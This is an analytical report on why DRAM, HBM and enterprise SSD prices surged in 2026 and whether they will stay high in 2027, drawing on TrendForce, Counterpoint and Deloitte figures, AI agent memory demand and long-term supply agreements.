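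If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long. Keeping the cache between calls lets the system process each token only once. Without it, the system has to reprocess the whole conversation on every call, for a total of 2.55 million tokens, about 25 times as many. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the cache while a search or program runs, and an idle cache takes up as much memory as an active one.

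Estimates of how many more tokens agents use vary, partly because they measure different things. Nvidia says agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. In May, TrendForce estimated that heavy users were consuming up to four times as many tokens as before. By July, it was citing Nvidia data in which the average answer had grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to 30,000–40,000 tokens, mostly because newer models write out long chains of reasoning first. Nvidia sells the machines that process these tokens, so it has an interest in high estimates, and "up to" figures are a poor guide to typical use.

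Agents also need more ordinary processors (CPUs) to search, run code, handle files and manage the movement of caches. Each CPU comes with its own DRAM, so more CPUs per AI chip means more server DRAM even if the models and their caches stay the same.

#### TrendForce's argument in May

TrendForce described these effects together in May 2026, when it raised its forecasts for memory revenue. It argued that agents turn single questions into continuous loops and that longer conversations need proportionally larger caches, which increases demand for both HBM and server DRAM. It expected the number of CPUs to rise from one for every eight GPUs to one for every four or fewer. It also expected much of the extra data to go to SSDs, which use NAND flash, because HBM costs too much to use for everything and hard disks are too slow. Agents also search large databases, which adds to demand for fast SSDs,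 as TrendForce had pointed out in January in *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* (2026).

Most of TrendForce's explanation matches how the systems work, but it is wrong that the computation needed to recalculate a lost cache rises exponentially. With standard attention, it rises at most with the square of the conversation's length, which is still steep enough to make storing the cache worthwhile.

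The claim about CPUs is harder to assess. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) supports it, describing a shift from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards equal numbers. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026), published in June, also forecast that the ratio would approach one to one in systems that run models. But in July TrendForce called it a ratio of workloads, which isn't necessarily the same as a ratio of chips.

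TrendForce's main example, Nvidia's NVL72 rack, doesn't show a recent change either. The last three versions have all had 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs, or one CPU for every two GPUs. Any further increase has to come from ordinary servers and from the separate CPU racks that Nvidia and Arm introduced in 2026. A shortage of CPUs could hold it back. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in May that growth in server memory depended heavily on that shortage easing, and that some companies were choosing smaller modules in the meantime.

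TrendForce forecast that DRAM revenue would quadruple in 2026, to $618.7 billion, which is far more than makers could achieve by producing more chips. Most of that growth therefore has to come from higher prices. Agents are a good reason to expect demand for memory to grow, but TrendForce did not estimate how many bits they would add.

### How much memory is in a current AI system?

Nvidia's NVL72 racks have had the same number of chips across three versions, so comparing their specifications shows how memory per chip has changed. The figures come from Nvidia's pages for the GB200, the GB300 and the current Vera Rubin rack.

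| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 13.4 TB | 20 TB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM reading speed | 576 TB/s | up to 576 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| DRAM beside the CPUs | 17 TB | 17 TB | up to 54 TB |
| Total DRAM | about 30 TB | 37 TB | up to 75 TB |

Vera Rubin has about as much HBM as the GB300, but its HBM is 2.4 times as fast. Almost all of Vera Rubin's extra memory capacity is low-power DRAM beside the CPUs. This fits the view in TechInsights' *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) that long conversations and agents have made this memory a main concern for designers.

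Many racks will have less than the maximum. TrendForce reported in July that Nvidia had decided to halve the low-power DRAM on its Vera Rubin modules because suppliers could not promise enough. A rack would then have about 27 TB beside the CPUs and 48 TB in total, 29% more than a GB300 rack instead of twice as much.

Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs has 12,000 TB of HBM and up to 30,000 TB of low-power DRAM, not counting SSDs.

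## Why have memory prices risen so far?

Memory prices rose because makers could add very little supply in 2026, while cloud providers wanted much more memory and kept buying as it became more expensive. TrendForce forecasts that server DRAM will end 2026 at nearly four times its price a year earlier, and that enterprise SSD prices will have risen by about as much. The price of HBM, which makers sell under yearly contracts, hardly changed.

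### The price record

The table gives the change in contract prices from one quarter to the next.

| | Server DRAM | HBM4 | Enterprise SSDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +43–48% | – | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | +93–98% | – | about +80% |
| Second quarter | +53–58% | 0% | +48–53% |
| Third quarter | +13–18% (estimate) | 0% (estimate) | +20–25% |
| Fourth quarter | +3–8% (August forecast) | 0% (August forecast) | more than in the third quarter (October forecast) |

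TrendForce issued the 2026 figures for server DRAM and HBM4 with its August forecast. The 43–48% is TrendForce's last estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025, made as negotiations were ending. Since prices rose 64% over the second half of 2025, the third-quarter rise must have been about 13%. The SSD figures come from TrendForce's June review of the first quarter and from its reports *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 2Q26* and *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26*.

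The August forecast's 270% for server DRAM is the product of the midpoints of the four quarterly ranges:

**1.955 × 1.555 × 1.155 × 1.055 ≈ 3.70**

A price 3.70 times as high has risen by 270%. The rise is 244% using the low ends of the ranges and 299% using the high ends. A company that bought the same number of modules every quarter would have paid an average of about 3.05 times the late-2025 price over the year.

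TrendForce's October survey points to a somewhat larger rise. TrendForce forecast that prices for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026), and its forecast was the same on 1 December. The survey has no separate figure for server DRAM, but if server DRAM prices rise at the same rate, the total rise for 2026 would be about 295%. They may rise less, because long-term agreements are holding some makers' server prices below the market average (蘇, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, 2026).

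For enterprise SSDs, the October survey differs more from the August forecast. The midpoints for the first three quarters compound to a rise of about 232%, so the August forecast of 235% for the year implied almost no rise in the fourth. But in October TrendForce expected enterprise SSDs to be the only kind of memory whose price rise would speed up. Even if the fourth-quarter rise matched the third quarter's, enterprise SSD prices would end the year more than 300% higher.

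All these prices come from one firm's surveys, but revenue figures from a rival, Counterpoint Research, broadly agree with them. Counterpoint found that third-quarter DRAM revenue was nearly five times its level a year earlier, while bit shipments grew only about 4%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the 4% also covers a full year, the average price per bit rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. By TrendForce's figures, server DRAM prices rose to 5.1 times their earlier level over the same period, and flat HBM prices would pull the overall average below that.

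#### Contract prices and actual bills

Contract prices can rise much faster than the average prices makers receive. In the fourth quarter of 2025, conventional DRAM contract prices rose 45–50% (Evertiq, 2026), but the industry's DRAM revenue rose only 29.4%. One reason, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, is that the American maker Micron had negotiated its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals, so its average price rose only about 17%. Buyers' average costs therefore rose later than the table suggests.

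#### TrendForce's forecasts

TrendForce badly underestimated the start of the rise. In September, *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter. Five weeks later, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised that forecast to 18–23%, still less than half the eventual rise. TrendForce also raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026, from 55–60% in early January to 90–95% in early February.

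The forecasts have since been steadier. TrendForce predicted a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter in July and still estimated 13–18% in October.

### Why makers could not produce more

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A maker can produce more bits by fitting more on each wafer, the silicon disc it cuts into chips, or by processing more wafers. Processing more wafers requires more cleanroom, the dust-free factory space that holds the machines.

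A memory factory often takes three to five years to build and bring up to full production, according to the consultancy Deloitte. A company that wanted a factory running at full output in 2026 would therefore have had to commit to it between 2021 and 2023, before cloud providers were planning to spend anything like this much.

Memory makers were still cautious in 2025. Early that year, NAND flash makers were limiting production to bring supply back into line with demand, according to TrendForce's *AI Demand Fuels Enterprise SSD Growth* (2025). In October 2025, TrendForce expected server shipments to grow only about 4% in 2026, though with more memory in each server. Its *DRAM/NAND Flash 2026 Capex* described makers' investment plans for 2026 as conservative, though they might increase. Most DRAM investment was going into finer manufacturing processes and HBM, partly because makers had little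 cleanroom space left to fill.

Spending plans have grown a lot since then. Deloitte expects the three largest memory makers' combined capital spending in 2027 to be nearly 4.4 times its 2024 level. Very little of that money could have added to supply in 2026.

DRAM makers also had very little stock to sell. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* described their inventories as almost depleted in November 2025. Inventories were still at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, when industry revenue rose 59.5% while bit shipments grew only modestly, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. To increase output, the three large makers relied mainly on finer processes, though they were also adding some wafers by buying existing cleanrooms and clearing other products out of their own.

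Production was also delayed after the wafer stage. By October, shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity were limiting the number of server modules that makers could finish. Makers had shifted production towards the smaller RDIMMs that customers wanted, but the mix of modules still didn't match the orders.

### How much wafer space does HBM take?

HBM needs more silicon than other DRAM for the same number of bits. Its dies are larger, partly because the vertical connections through the stack take up room, and stacking the dies creates more chances for a defect. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's shares of wafers and bits. The last row of this table is calculated from those shares.

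| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Wafer area per bit, compared with other DRAM | 2.5 times | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |

The ratios are approximate. The wafer shares are for the end of each year, while the bit shares seem to cover the whole year. Because HBM production is growing, this mismatch would make the ratios a little too high.

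Suppose makers process 100 wafers and each wafer of ordinary DRAM yields one unit of memory. If 22 wafers go to HBM, as in 2026, they produce 78 units of ordinary DRAM and about 7.7 units of HBM. If they move another eight wafers to HBM, ordinary DRAM falls 10%, to 70 units, while HBM rises to only about 10.5 units. Total output falls by 6%. Finer processes would have to make up that 6% before the total supply of bits could grow.

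The shift within 2026 was smaller. HBM's share of wafers rose by four percentage points, which leaves ordinary DRAM with about 5% fewer wafers if the total stays the same. How much a 5% loss contributed to the near quadrupling of prices depends on how buyers respond to a shortage.

### How a small shortage becomes a large price rise

Each memory maker quotes its large customers a price for the coming quarter and discusses how much it can deliver. These talks often run into the quarter. TrendForce reported that the talks for the third quarter of 2026 slipped into August because buyers and sellers could not agree. A customer that dislikes a quote can normally threaten to buy elsewhere, but in a shortage the other makers have sold out too, and a customer that holds out may lose its supply to one that will pay.

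A cloud provider can't run a server without memory, however much it has spent on the processors, the rack and the building. Memory would have to become extremely expensive before leaving the server idle was cheaper than buying the memory.

Suppose buyers want 100 units of memory and makers have only 95. Cloud providers want 50 units and would still order all 50 if the price doubled. PC and phone makers want the other 50 and would cut their orders by 10%, to 45, at double the price. The price therefore has to double to cut demand by five units. All buyers pay the doubled price, so the 95 units cost twice what they would have at the old price. Real negotiations are more complicated, but a shortage of a few percent can raise prices several times over if the largest buyers barely respond to price.

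There is good evidence that cloud providers didn't respond much to higher prices. TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Oct. 2025* reported that they weren't strongly resisting the increases. By January, American cloud providers were locking in capacity and forcing other buyers to accept higher prices, according to TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026). In *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), TrendForce expected DRAM for PCs to at least double in price in the first quarter, compared with a rise of about 90% for server DRAM. Unexpectedly strong PC sales had added to the shortage of PC DRAM.

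In the second quarter, memory makers raised prices most where they had lagged. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) calls this "catch-up pricing". This makes sense for a company that can switch capacity between products, since it would cut supply first to the buyers paying least.

#### Stockpiling

Some of the demand came from buyers preparing for worse shortages. A lack of CPUs slowed server assembly in the second quarter of 2026, so American cloud providers' stocks of DRAM grew. The providers kept buying because they expected server DRAM to be scarce in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). In the SSD market, TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 1Q26* (2026) reported panic buying and double booking, which means ordering the same goods from more than one supplier in the hope that one will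 deliver.

Stockpiling and double booking raise prices without putting more memory into working servers. TrendForce did not estimate how much they contributed to the price rise, so it's hard to tell how much of it reflects real use. Cloud providers' memory stocks grew while they were short of CPUs, which suggests that the contribution was more than trivial.

#### What long-term agreements changed

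Several American cloud providers now had price limits in long-term agreements, so TrendForce expected most of the price increases from the third quarter onwards to fall on buyers without such agreements and on any extra memory the providers bought outside them. Evertiq reports that the providers' additional RDIMM orders were the main reason contract prices rose that quarter.

By December, price ceilings covered nearly half of the volume purchased, so an average price rise can combine two very different prices. If the price of half the volume stays flat and the average rises 12.5%, the price of the other half has to rise 25%. Cloud providers with agreements probably pay less than the average contract price for much of their memory, so applying that average to all their purchases would overestimate their spending.

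### Why HBM prices did not rise

Makers and buyers agree on HBM prices one year at a time, and they began setting the 2026 prices before the shortage. Nvidia opened talks for 2026 with the three makers in May 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Buyers had the stronger position at the time, and the first 2026 prices for HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, were well below those for 2025.

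When other DRAM became scarce, makers reopened some of these contracts. By December 2025, TrendForce expected HBM3e prices to rise slightly in 2026 instead of falling. The price of HBM4 did not change.

As a result, HBM became less profitable than DDR5, the ordinary server memory. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e cost more than four times as much as DDR5. If that means four times as much per bit, and an HBM bit takes 2.5 times the wafer area, a wafer of HBM brought in about 1.6 times as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5. DDR5 prices then rose 64% by the end of the year and nearly doubled in the next quarter. If HBM prices had stayed the same, HBM would have cost about 1.25 times as much per bit as DDR5 by March 2026, and a wafer of DDR5 would have brought in at least twice as much revenue as a wafer of HBM.

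TrendForce's more detailed estimate, which also accounts for die size and defects, gives the same timing, with 64-gigabyte DDR5 modules overtaking HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026. In October 2025, TrendForce had predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM in that quarter. That forecast was much more accurate than its price forecasts at the time.

Makers now want to close this gap in their 2027 contracts. In June, TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026) described them as pushing for prices that would make a wafer of HBM worth as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM. They can credibly threaten to shift some production capacity from HBM to DDR5, because the two compete for the same capacity.

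Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year to the third quarter of 2026. But revenue from the DDR family, which includes server and PC memory, rose 500%, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell. HBM4 costs more per bit than most other DRAM, so shipping more of it can raise the average DRAM price even if HBM4's own price doesn't change. This probably explains why TrendForce's October forecast of fourth-quarter DRAM price rises was higher with HBM included (15–20%) than without it (10–15%).

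### Why flash prices followed

NAND flash became scarce partly because DRAM was scarce. By early 2026 makers could not fill their orders for flash, but they expected DRAM to be so profitable that they converted some flash production lines to DRAM. They could then increase flash output in the short term only by moving to finer manufacturing processes.

A shortage of hard disks also pushed up memory prices. These older, slower drives still hold much of the world's stored data. When they ran short in late 2025, some cloud providers bought SSDs instead, according to TrendForce's *4Q25 Memory Price Forecast* (2025). SSDs also often contain a little DRAM to keep track of where data is stored. In July 2026, SSD makers were short of this DRAM, which limited the supply of small, fast enterprise SSDs, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

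The supply of enterprise SSDs grew little in the first quarter of 2026 but appears to have grown faster in the second. In the first quarter, revenue rose 86.1% to $18.46 billion while prices rose about 80%, so shipments grew by only about 3%. In the second quarter, the five largest sellers doubled their enterprise SSD revenue to $37.59 billion, according to TrendForce's *Higher Prices and Shipments Drive Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors’ Revenue* (2026). Prices rose by about half, which implies that shipments grew by roughly a third, although a change in the mix of drives could account for some of that growth.

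Makers achieved this increase largely by shifting flash from consumer products to data centres. The $37.59 billion was equal to about 55% of the flash revenue that TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) gives for the five largest listed flash brands that quarter. With more SSDs available, buyers began to resist price rises, which slowed to 20–25% in the third quarter. SSDs had also become so expensive compared with hard disks that some companies had less reason to choose them.

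Then cloud providers ordered more memory for AI services. TrendForce now expects demand for enterprise SSDs, measured in bits, to grow more than 80% in 2026. Buyers had reserved most of the additional output, so little of it reached the open market.

### What phone and PC makers lost

Memory makers have increased supply to servers partly by reducing supply to other customers. DRAM makers kept delivering the amounts they had promised PC companies for 2026 but moved other capacity to server products, and they did much the same with phone memory. PC brands responded by fitting smaller SSDs in their mainstream models, and phone companies cut production.

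Moving capacity did not satisfy every AI customer either. In June, makers could supply only about 60% of the low-power DRAM that Nvidia wanted.

Customers that still needed older kinds of memory turned to smaller Taiwanese makers. Nanya's DRAM revenue rose 59.9% in the third quarter to nearly $4.2 billion, and Winbond's rose 48.9%. These companies mostly use older manufacturing processes, so they can replace some of the memory for televisions and network equipment but not much of what AI servers need.

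TrendForce gives two reasons for smaller price rises in the fourth quarter. Phone and PC makers are now close to the most they can pay, and long-term agreements contain price ceilings.

### Comparison with 2017–2019

In *AI-Fueled Supercycle Propels Memory Market Revenue* (2026), TrendForce compares the present rise with the last great memory boom, in 2017–2019, which it attributes mainly to the expansion of cloud data centres. It argues that the present boom is different because cloud providers are leading it instead of the makers of phones, PCs and other devices. These claims don't fit together well. Presumably cloud providers drove much of the growth in 2017 but were a smaller part of the market than they are now.

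TrendForce considers the current price increases larger than any in the earlier boom. In February, it expected the first-quarter rise in server DRAM prices to be the largest quarterly increase on record. It also considers supply tighter now than in the earlier boom.

In past cycles, new demand typically pushed prices much higher for 12 to 18 months, according to Deloitte. Server DRAM prices have been rising since the third quarter of 2025, so this rise will have lasted 18 months by the end of 2026. Deloitte expects this cycle to last longer than past ones because advanced memory factories now take more time and money to build.

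However, TrendForce observes that memory makers can turn investment into extra output more efficiently than contract processor manufacturers, because memory products are fairly standard and need fewer manufacturing steps than processors. Cloud providers have also built up stocks of DRAM, which would let them cut orders for a while without building fewer servers.

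## Will memory prices stay high in 2027?

DRAM prices will probably stay high throughout 2027, while NAND flash prices will probably fall. TrendForce has forecast this since July, and most other evidence supports it. In November, TrendForce brought the expected fall in flash prices forward to early 2027. Even if DRAM prices stopped rising at the end of 2026, cloud providers would pay a higher average price in 2027 than in 2026, because they bought some of their 2026 memory before prices had finished rising.

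### The November revision

On 25 November 2026, TrendForce cut its forecasts of worldwide memory revenue for 2027. It now expects $1,153 billion for DRAM, up 69% from 2026, and $419.3 billion for NAND flash, up 29%, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) also reports that both forecasts were cut, but doesn't give the old numbers. The new forecasts are still well above TrendForce's May forecasts.

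| | 2026, May forecast | 2026, November (implied) | 2027, May forecast | 2027, November forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | $618.7 billion | about $682 billion | $903.3 billion | $1,153 billion |
| NAND flash | $270.6 billion | about $325 billion | $379.4 billion | $419.3 billion |
| Total | $889.3 billion | about $1,007 billion | $1,283 billion | $1,572 billion |

The implied figures for 2026 come from dividing the 2027 forecasts by their growth rates. TrendForce must have raised its 2027 DRAM forecast by more than $250 billion at some point between May and November, then reversed part of the increase, though it is unclear how much.

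TrendForce is also much more optimistic about memory makers' sales than Gartner, another large research firm. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast memory revenue of $837 billion in 2026 and $1,076 billion in 2027, a 28% increase. TrendForce's November total for 2027 is 46% higher than Gartner's. Less than half of that gap comes from TrendForce's higher 2026 figure, and the rest comes from faster growth.

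#### Why TrendForce cut its forecasts

Chinese cloud providers began cutting their planned 2027 purchases of enterprise SSDs in the middle of the fourth quarter of 2026 because they feared a GPU shortage, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *TrendForce знизила прогноз виручки ринку пам'яті на 2027 рік* (2026). Without GPUs for new AI servers, they would have little use for the drives. 권 (2026) reported in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* that the providers also had large stocks already and that their AI services were taking longer than expected to make money.

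North American cloud providers ordered more SSDs, but not enough to offset the Chinese cuts. Some Chinese providers had also cut their server DRAM orders early in the fourth quarter, though only for memory outside their long-term agreements, and North American buyers quickly bought all the memory they gave up. TrendForce still expects DRAM demand, measured in bits, to grow strongly, so lower expected prices probably explain most of the cut to its DRAM revenue forecast.

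The four Chinese companies among the nine cloud providers account for about a tenth of the group's capital spending, but their cuts could move the flash market towards a surplus because supply was already growing quickly. In July, TrendForce expected flash supply to overtake demand in the second half of 2027, partly because Chinese makers were expanding, according to Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027*. TrendForce now expects prices to start falling about two quarters earlier.

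### The expected price path

TrendForce gave quarterly forecasts for conventional DRAM at an event in Seoul on 18 November, a week before the revision. The DRAM figures below come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), and the flash figures come from 권.

| Change from the previous quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10–15% | +8–13% |
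| First quarter of 2027 | +5–10% | 0 to −5% |
| Second quarter | +3–8% | falling |
| Third quarter | 0 to +5% | falling |
| Fourth quarter | 0 to +5% | falling |

DRAM prices would rise about 19% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027 at the midpoints of these ranges, 8% at the low ends and 31% at the high ends. A week later TrendForce said prices might be flat in the second half of the year, which matches the low ends of its ranges for that period.

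TrendForce expects every type of flash product to become cheaper from the second quarter of 2027 onwards. It did not say by how much, but its revenue forecast gives some idea. It expects makers to produce 25–30% more bits in 2027 and earn 29% more revenue, so the average price per bit would be about the same as in 2026. But flash prices rose during 2026 and will end the year well above its average, so they would have to fall in 2027 for the two averages to match. If all flash followed the path of enterprise SSDs, with a rise of about 10% in the fourth quarter, the year-end price would be about 28% above the 2026 average.

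For the 2027 average to match the 2026 average, prices would then have to average about 22% below their level at the end of 2026. With a fall of only 2.5% in the first quarter, they would have to drop around 14% in each of the other three. Makers may well avoid some of this steep decline by holding back stock or running their factories below capacity, as they did in early 2025. They would then sell fewer bits than the calculation assumes.

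### How the 2026 rise carries over into 2027

An annual average can rise even when prices don't rise during the year. The server memory module that cost $1,000 in mid-2025 cost $1,640 at the end of that year. By the quarterly figures behind the August forecast, its price in 2026 would be:

| | Price |
|---|---|
| First quarter | $3,206 |
| Second quarter | $4,986 |
| Third quarter | $5,758 |
| Fourth quarter | $6,075 |
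| Average for 2026 | $5,006 |

If the module stayed at $6,075 throughout 2027, its average price would still be 21% higher than in 2026. This is called the carry-over effect. A provider that bought one module each quarter would spend $24,300 in 2027, up from about $20,000 in 2026.

The carry-over increases to 27% if server DRAM prices rise 12.5% in the fourth quarter instead of the 5.5% used above. The 12.5% is the middle of the range for conventional DRAM in TrendForce's later forecast. With TrendForce's expected increases during 2027 included, the average price in 2027 would be 38% above 2026 using the August figure for the fourth quarter, or 45% using the later one.

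Based on the August figures, prices would have to fall by 7–8% in every quarter of 2027 for the year's average to match 2026's. Cheaper memory late in the year would therefore have little effect on the providers' 2027 budgets, but a much larger effect on those for 2028.

Carry-over also makes the DRAM revenue forecast easier to believe. Counterpoint put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Working backwards with TrendForce's quarterly growth rates gives about $460 billion for the first three quarters. That leaves about $220 billion for the fourth quarter if the year's total is $682 billion. If quarterly revenue stayed at that level throughout 2027, the year's total would be about $880 billion, about 30% more than in 2026.

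DRAM makers would need another 30% in revenue to reach $1,153 billion. The expected price rises for conventional DRAM would provide about half of that increase. The rest would have to come from higher output and higher HBM prices, which is plausible if the new HBM contracts turn out as makers hope.

### How far could HBM prices rise?

HBM prices could rise by 70–140% in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), which contains the August forecast. TrendForce did not explain the range, but it is probably based on memory makers' demand that a wafer of HBM bring in as much revenue as a wafer of conventional DRAM.

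In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e cost a little over four times as much per bit as DDR5. Server DDR5 has since risen to about six times its mid-2025 price while the price of HBM has hardly changed, so by the end of 2026 HBM should cost only about two-thirds as much per bit as DDR5. But each bit of HBM takes up about 2.9 times as much wafer area. For a wafer of HBM to bring in as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5, HBM would have to cost about 2.9 times as much per bit, which would require its price to rise about 340%.

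Even after a price rise of 70–140%, a wafer of HBM would bring in only about 40–55% as much as a wafer of DDR5. This is a rough calculation, since it starts from HBM3e, which is older and costs less per bit than HBM4. Still, TrendForce's range is far below the rise needed to match DDR5's revenue per wafer, and looks like an estimate of what Nvidia and other buyers will accept.

In November, TrendForce also gave a 2027 price range for HBM4 of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, EconoTimes reports. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM in one Rubin GPU would cost about $6,900 to $12,700. The top of this range is 83% above the bottom, compared with about 40% in August, so TrendForce seems to have become less certain about HBM prices as the negotiations went on.

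The low end would be cheap compared with ordinary memory. On 27 November the average spot price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $60.33, or $3.77 per gigabit. Spot buyers are small and pay more than cloud providers with long-term agreements, so this comparison overstates the difference.

Since HBM4 prices were flat in 2026, HBM has no carry-over from that year. Whatever increase makers and buyers agree on will apply to most purchases from the start of the new contracts, so it should raise the 2027 average price by about the same percentage.

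### What long-term agreements do to prices

A long-term agreement commits a memory maker to deliver a certain amount over several years and the customer to buy it. Cloud providers and AI companies have been signing agreements that last three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes.

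The price in such an agreement can still follow the market between a floor, the least the maker will accept, and a ceiling, the most the customer will pay. Suppose an agreement for the server module above has a floor of $4,500 and a ceiling of $6,500. If the market price rose from $6,075 to about $7,200 by the end of 2027, as TrendForce's midpoints imply, the customer would pay $6,500. If it fell to $4,000, the customer would pay $4,500.

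TrendForce's August forecast mentions price ceilings in some agreements, which protect cloud providers' budgets, but doesn't mention price floors, which would protect memory makers' investments in new factories. An agreement without a floor guarantees how much a maker will sell but lets the price fall, so the maker's revenue can drop even if it is sold out for years.

According to 권, SK hynix told investors in October that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM output through 2029, including amounts it was still discussing with customers. Signed agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. This is good evidence that large customers expect to need the memory, since they are willing to commit to buying it, but much weaker evidence about price. Customers can also still change their minds about the amounts they haven't signed for.

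#### Why supply can shrink while production grows

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to fall by 30–50% for two to three quarters. If this refers to total production, it conflicts with most other evidence about the market. TrendForce expects DRAM output to grow in 2027, and no maker has announced cuts on that scale.

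Long-term agreements are a more likely explanation. Suppose a maker produces 100 units of DRAM and raises the amount reserved under such agreements from 50 units to 70. The supply left for customers without agreements falls from 50 units to 30, a 40% drop, even though the maker produces as much as before.

Customers without agreements include many of the companies that assemble DRAM chips into modules for PCs and smaller businesses. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) cites Gerry Chen, general manager of one such company, Taiwan's Team Group. Module makers notice a shortage early because the memory makers serve them last. Module makers also hold inventory that gains value when prices rise, so they have some interest in warning of shortages. Their reports are useful evidence about the open market but can't show how much memory the cloud providers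 will get.

The agreements may spread to other large buyers. In November, EconoTimes carried a Korean newspaper report that Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year DRAM deal beginning in 2027. Each such deal would shrink the open market and make its prices more volatile, because the same change in demand would be spread over fewer chips.

### What could bring prices down?

New factories are the surest way to end the shortage, but new DRAM factories will come too late to help much in 2027. In July, TrendForce expected several makers to open new capacity during 2027. They first have to finish the buildings, install the machines and prepare materials, so production would increase meaningfully only in the second half of the year. Because a wafer then takes months to pass through the factory, TrendForce did not expect substantial extra output before 2028.

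Makers can increase flash supply sooner. They are getting more bits from each wafer by adding layers of memory cells to each chip and making more chips that store four bits per cell. They are also adding factory space. TrendForce expects flash makers' capital spending to rise 26.7% in 2027, to $29.9 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

China's Yangtze Memory (YMTC) has become large enough to affect prices. According to Counterpoint, it shipped 14% of the world's flash in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung with 25% and SK hynix with 22%. TrendForce has noticed YMTC becoming more flexible in price negotiations. Price declines often begin this way, because customers can use one large seller's lower price to bargain with the others. Chinese companies also plan to build DRAM factories, and EconoTimes reports that most of that capacity should be available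 within two years.

#### Phones and PCs

TrendForce expects phone and notebook shipments to fall again in 2027. Device makers have used up the memory they bought cheaply, so retail prices will reflect more of the increase in memory prices. In September, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that a second round of phone price rises had weakened demand and that fourth-quarter contract prices for flash in phones would be flat.

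Weak phone and PC sales should hurt flash prices more than DRAM prices, because DRAM makers can still sell their surplus to server customers. Flash makers could do the same in 2026, but Chinese providers' cuts to SSD orders leave them with fewer buyers.

#### Early signs in the market

In late November, the spot price of a common type of flash wafer fell 3.2% from one reading to the next, and DDR5 chips fell 0.7%. Changes this small are weak evidence, and spot prices are a poor guide to cloud providers' contracts, but the fall in flash prices fits TrendForce's forecast.

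Counterpoint is somewhat less optimistic about DRAM prices than TrendForce. It expects smaller increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from about the middle of the year. The firms disagree about how soon DRAM prices will stop rising, but neither predicts a fall in 2027.

### What could keep DRAM scarce?

TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply was only 1–2% short of demand in 2026 and that the gap would widen in 2027. It expected server shipments to grow faster in 2027 than the 17% it forecast for 2026. Each server would also contain more memory, partly because new AI servers use additional low-power DRAM. Meanwhile, HBM would take up a larger share of DRAM wafers.

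Samsung agrees that the shortage will last, and predicted in October that memory would be scarce until 2028 because it can't build and equip new factories quickly. Samsung and SK hynix know their order books better than any outside analyst, but they also benefit when customers expect a long shortage, since worried customers sign long agreements and resist price rises less. TrendForce bases its supply estimates partly on these companies' plans, so its forecast is not fully independent of theirs.

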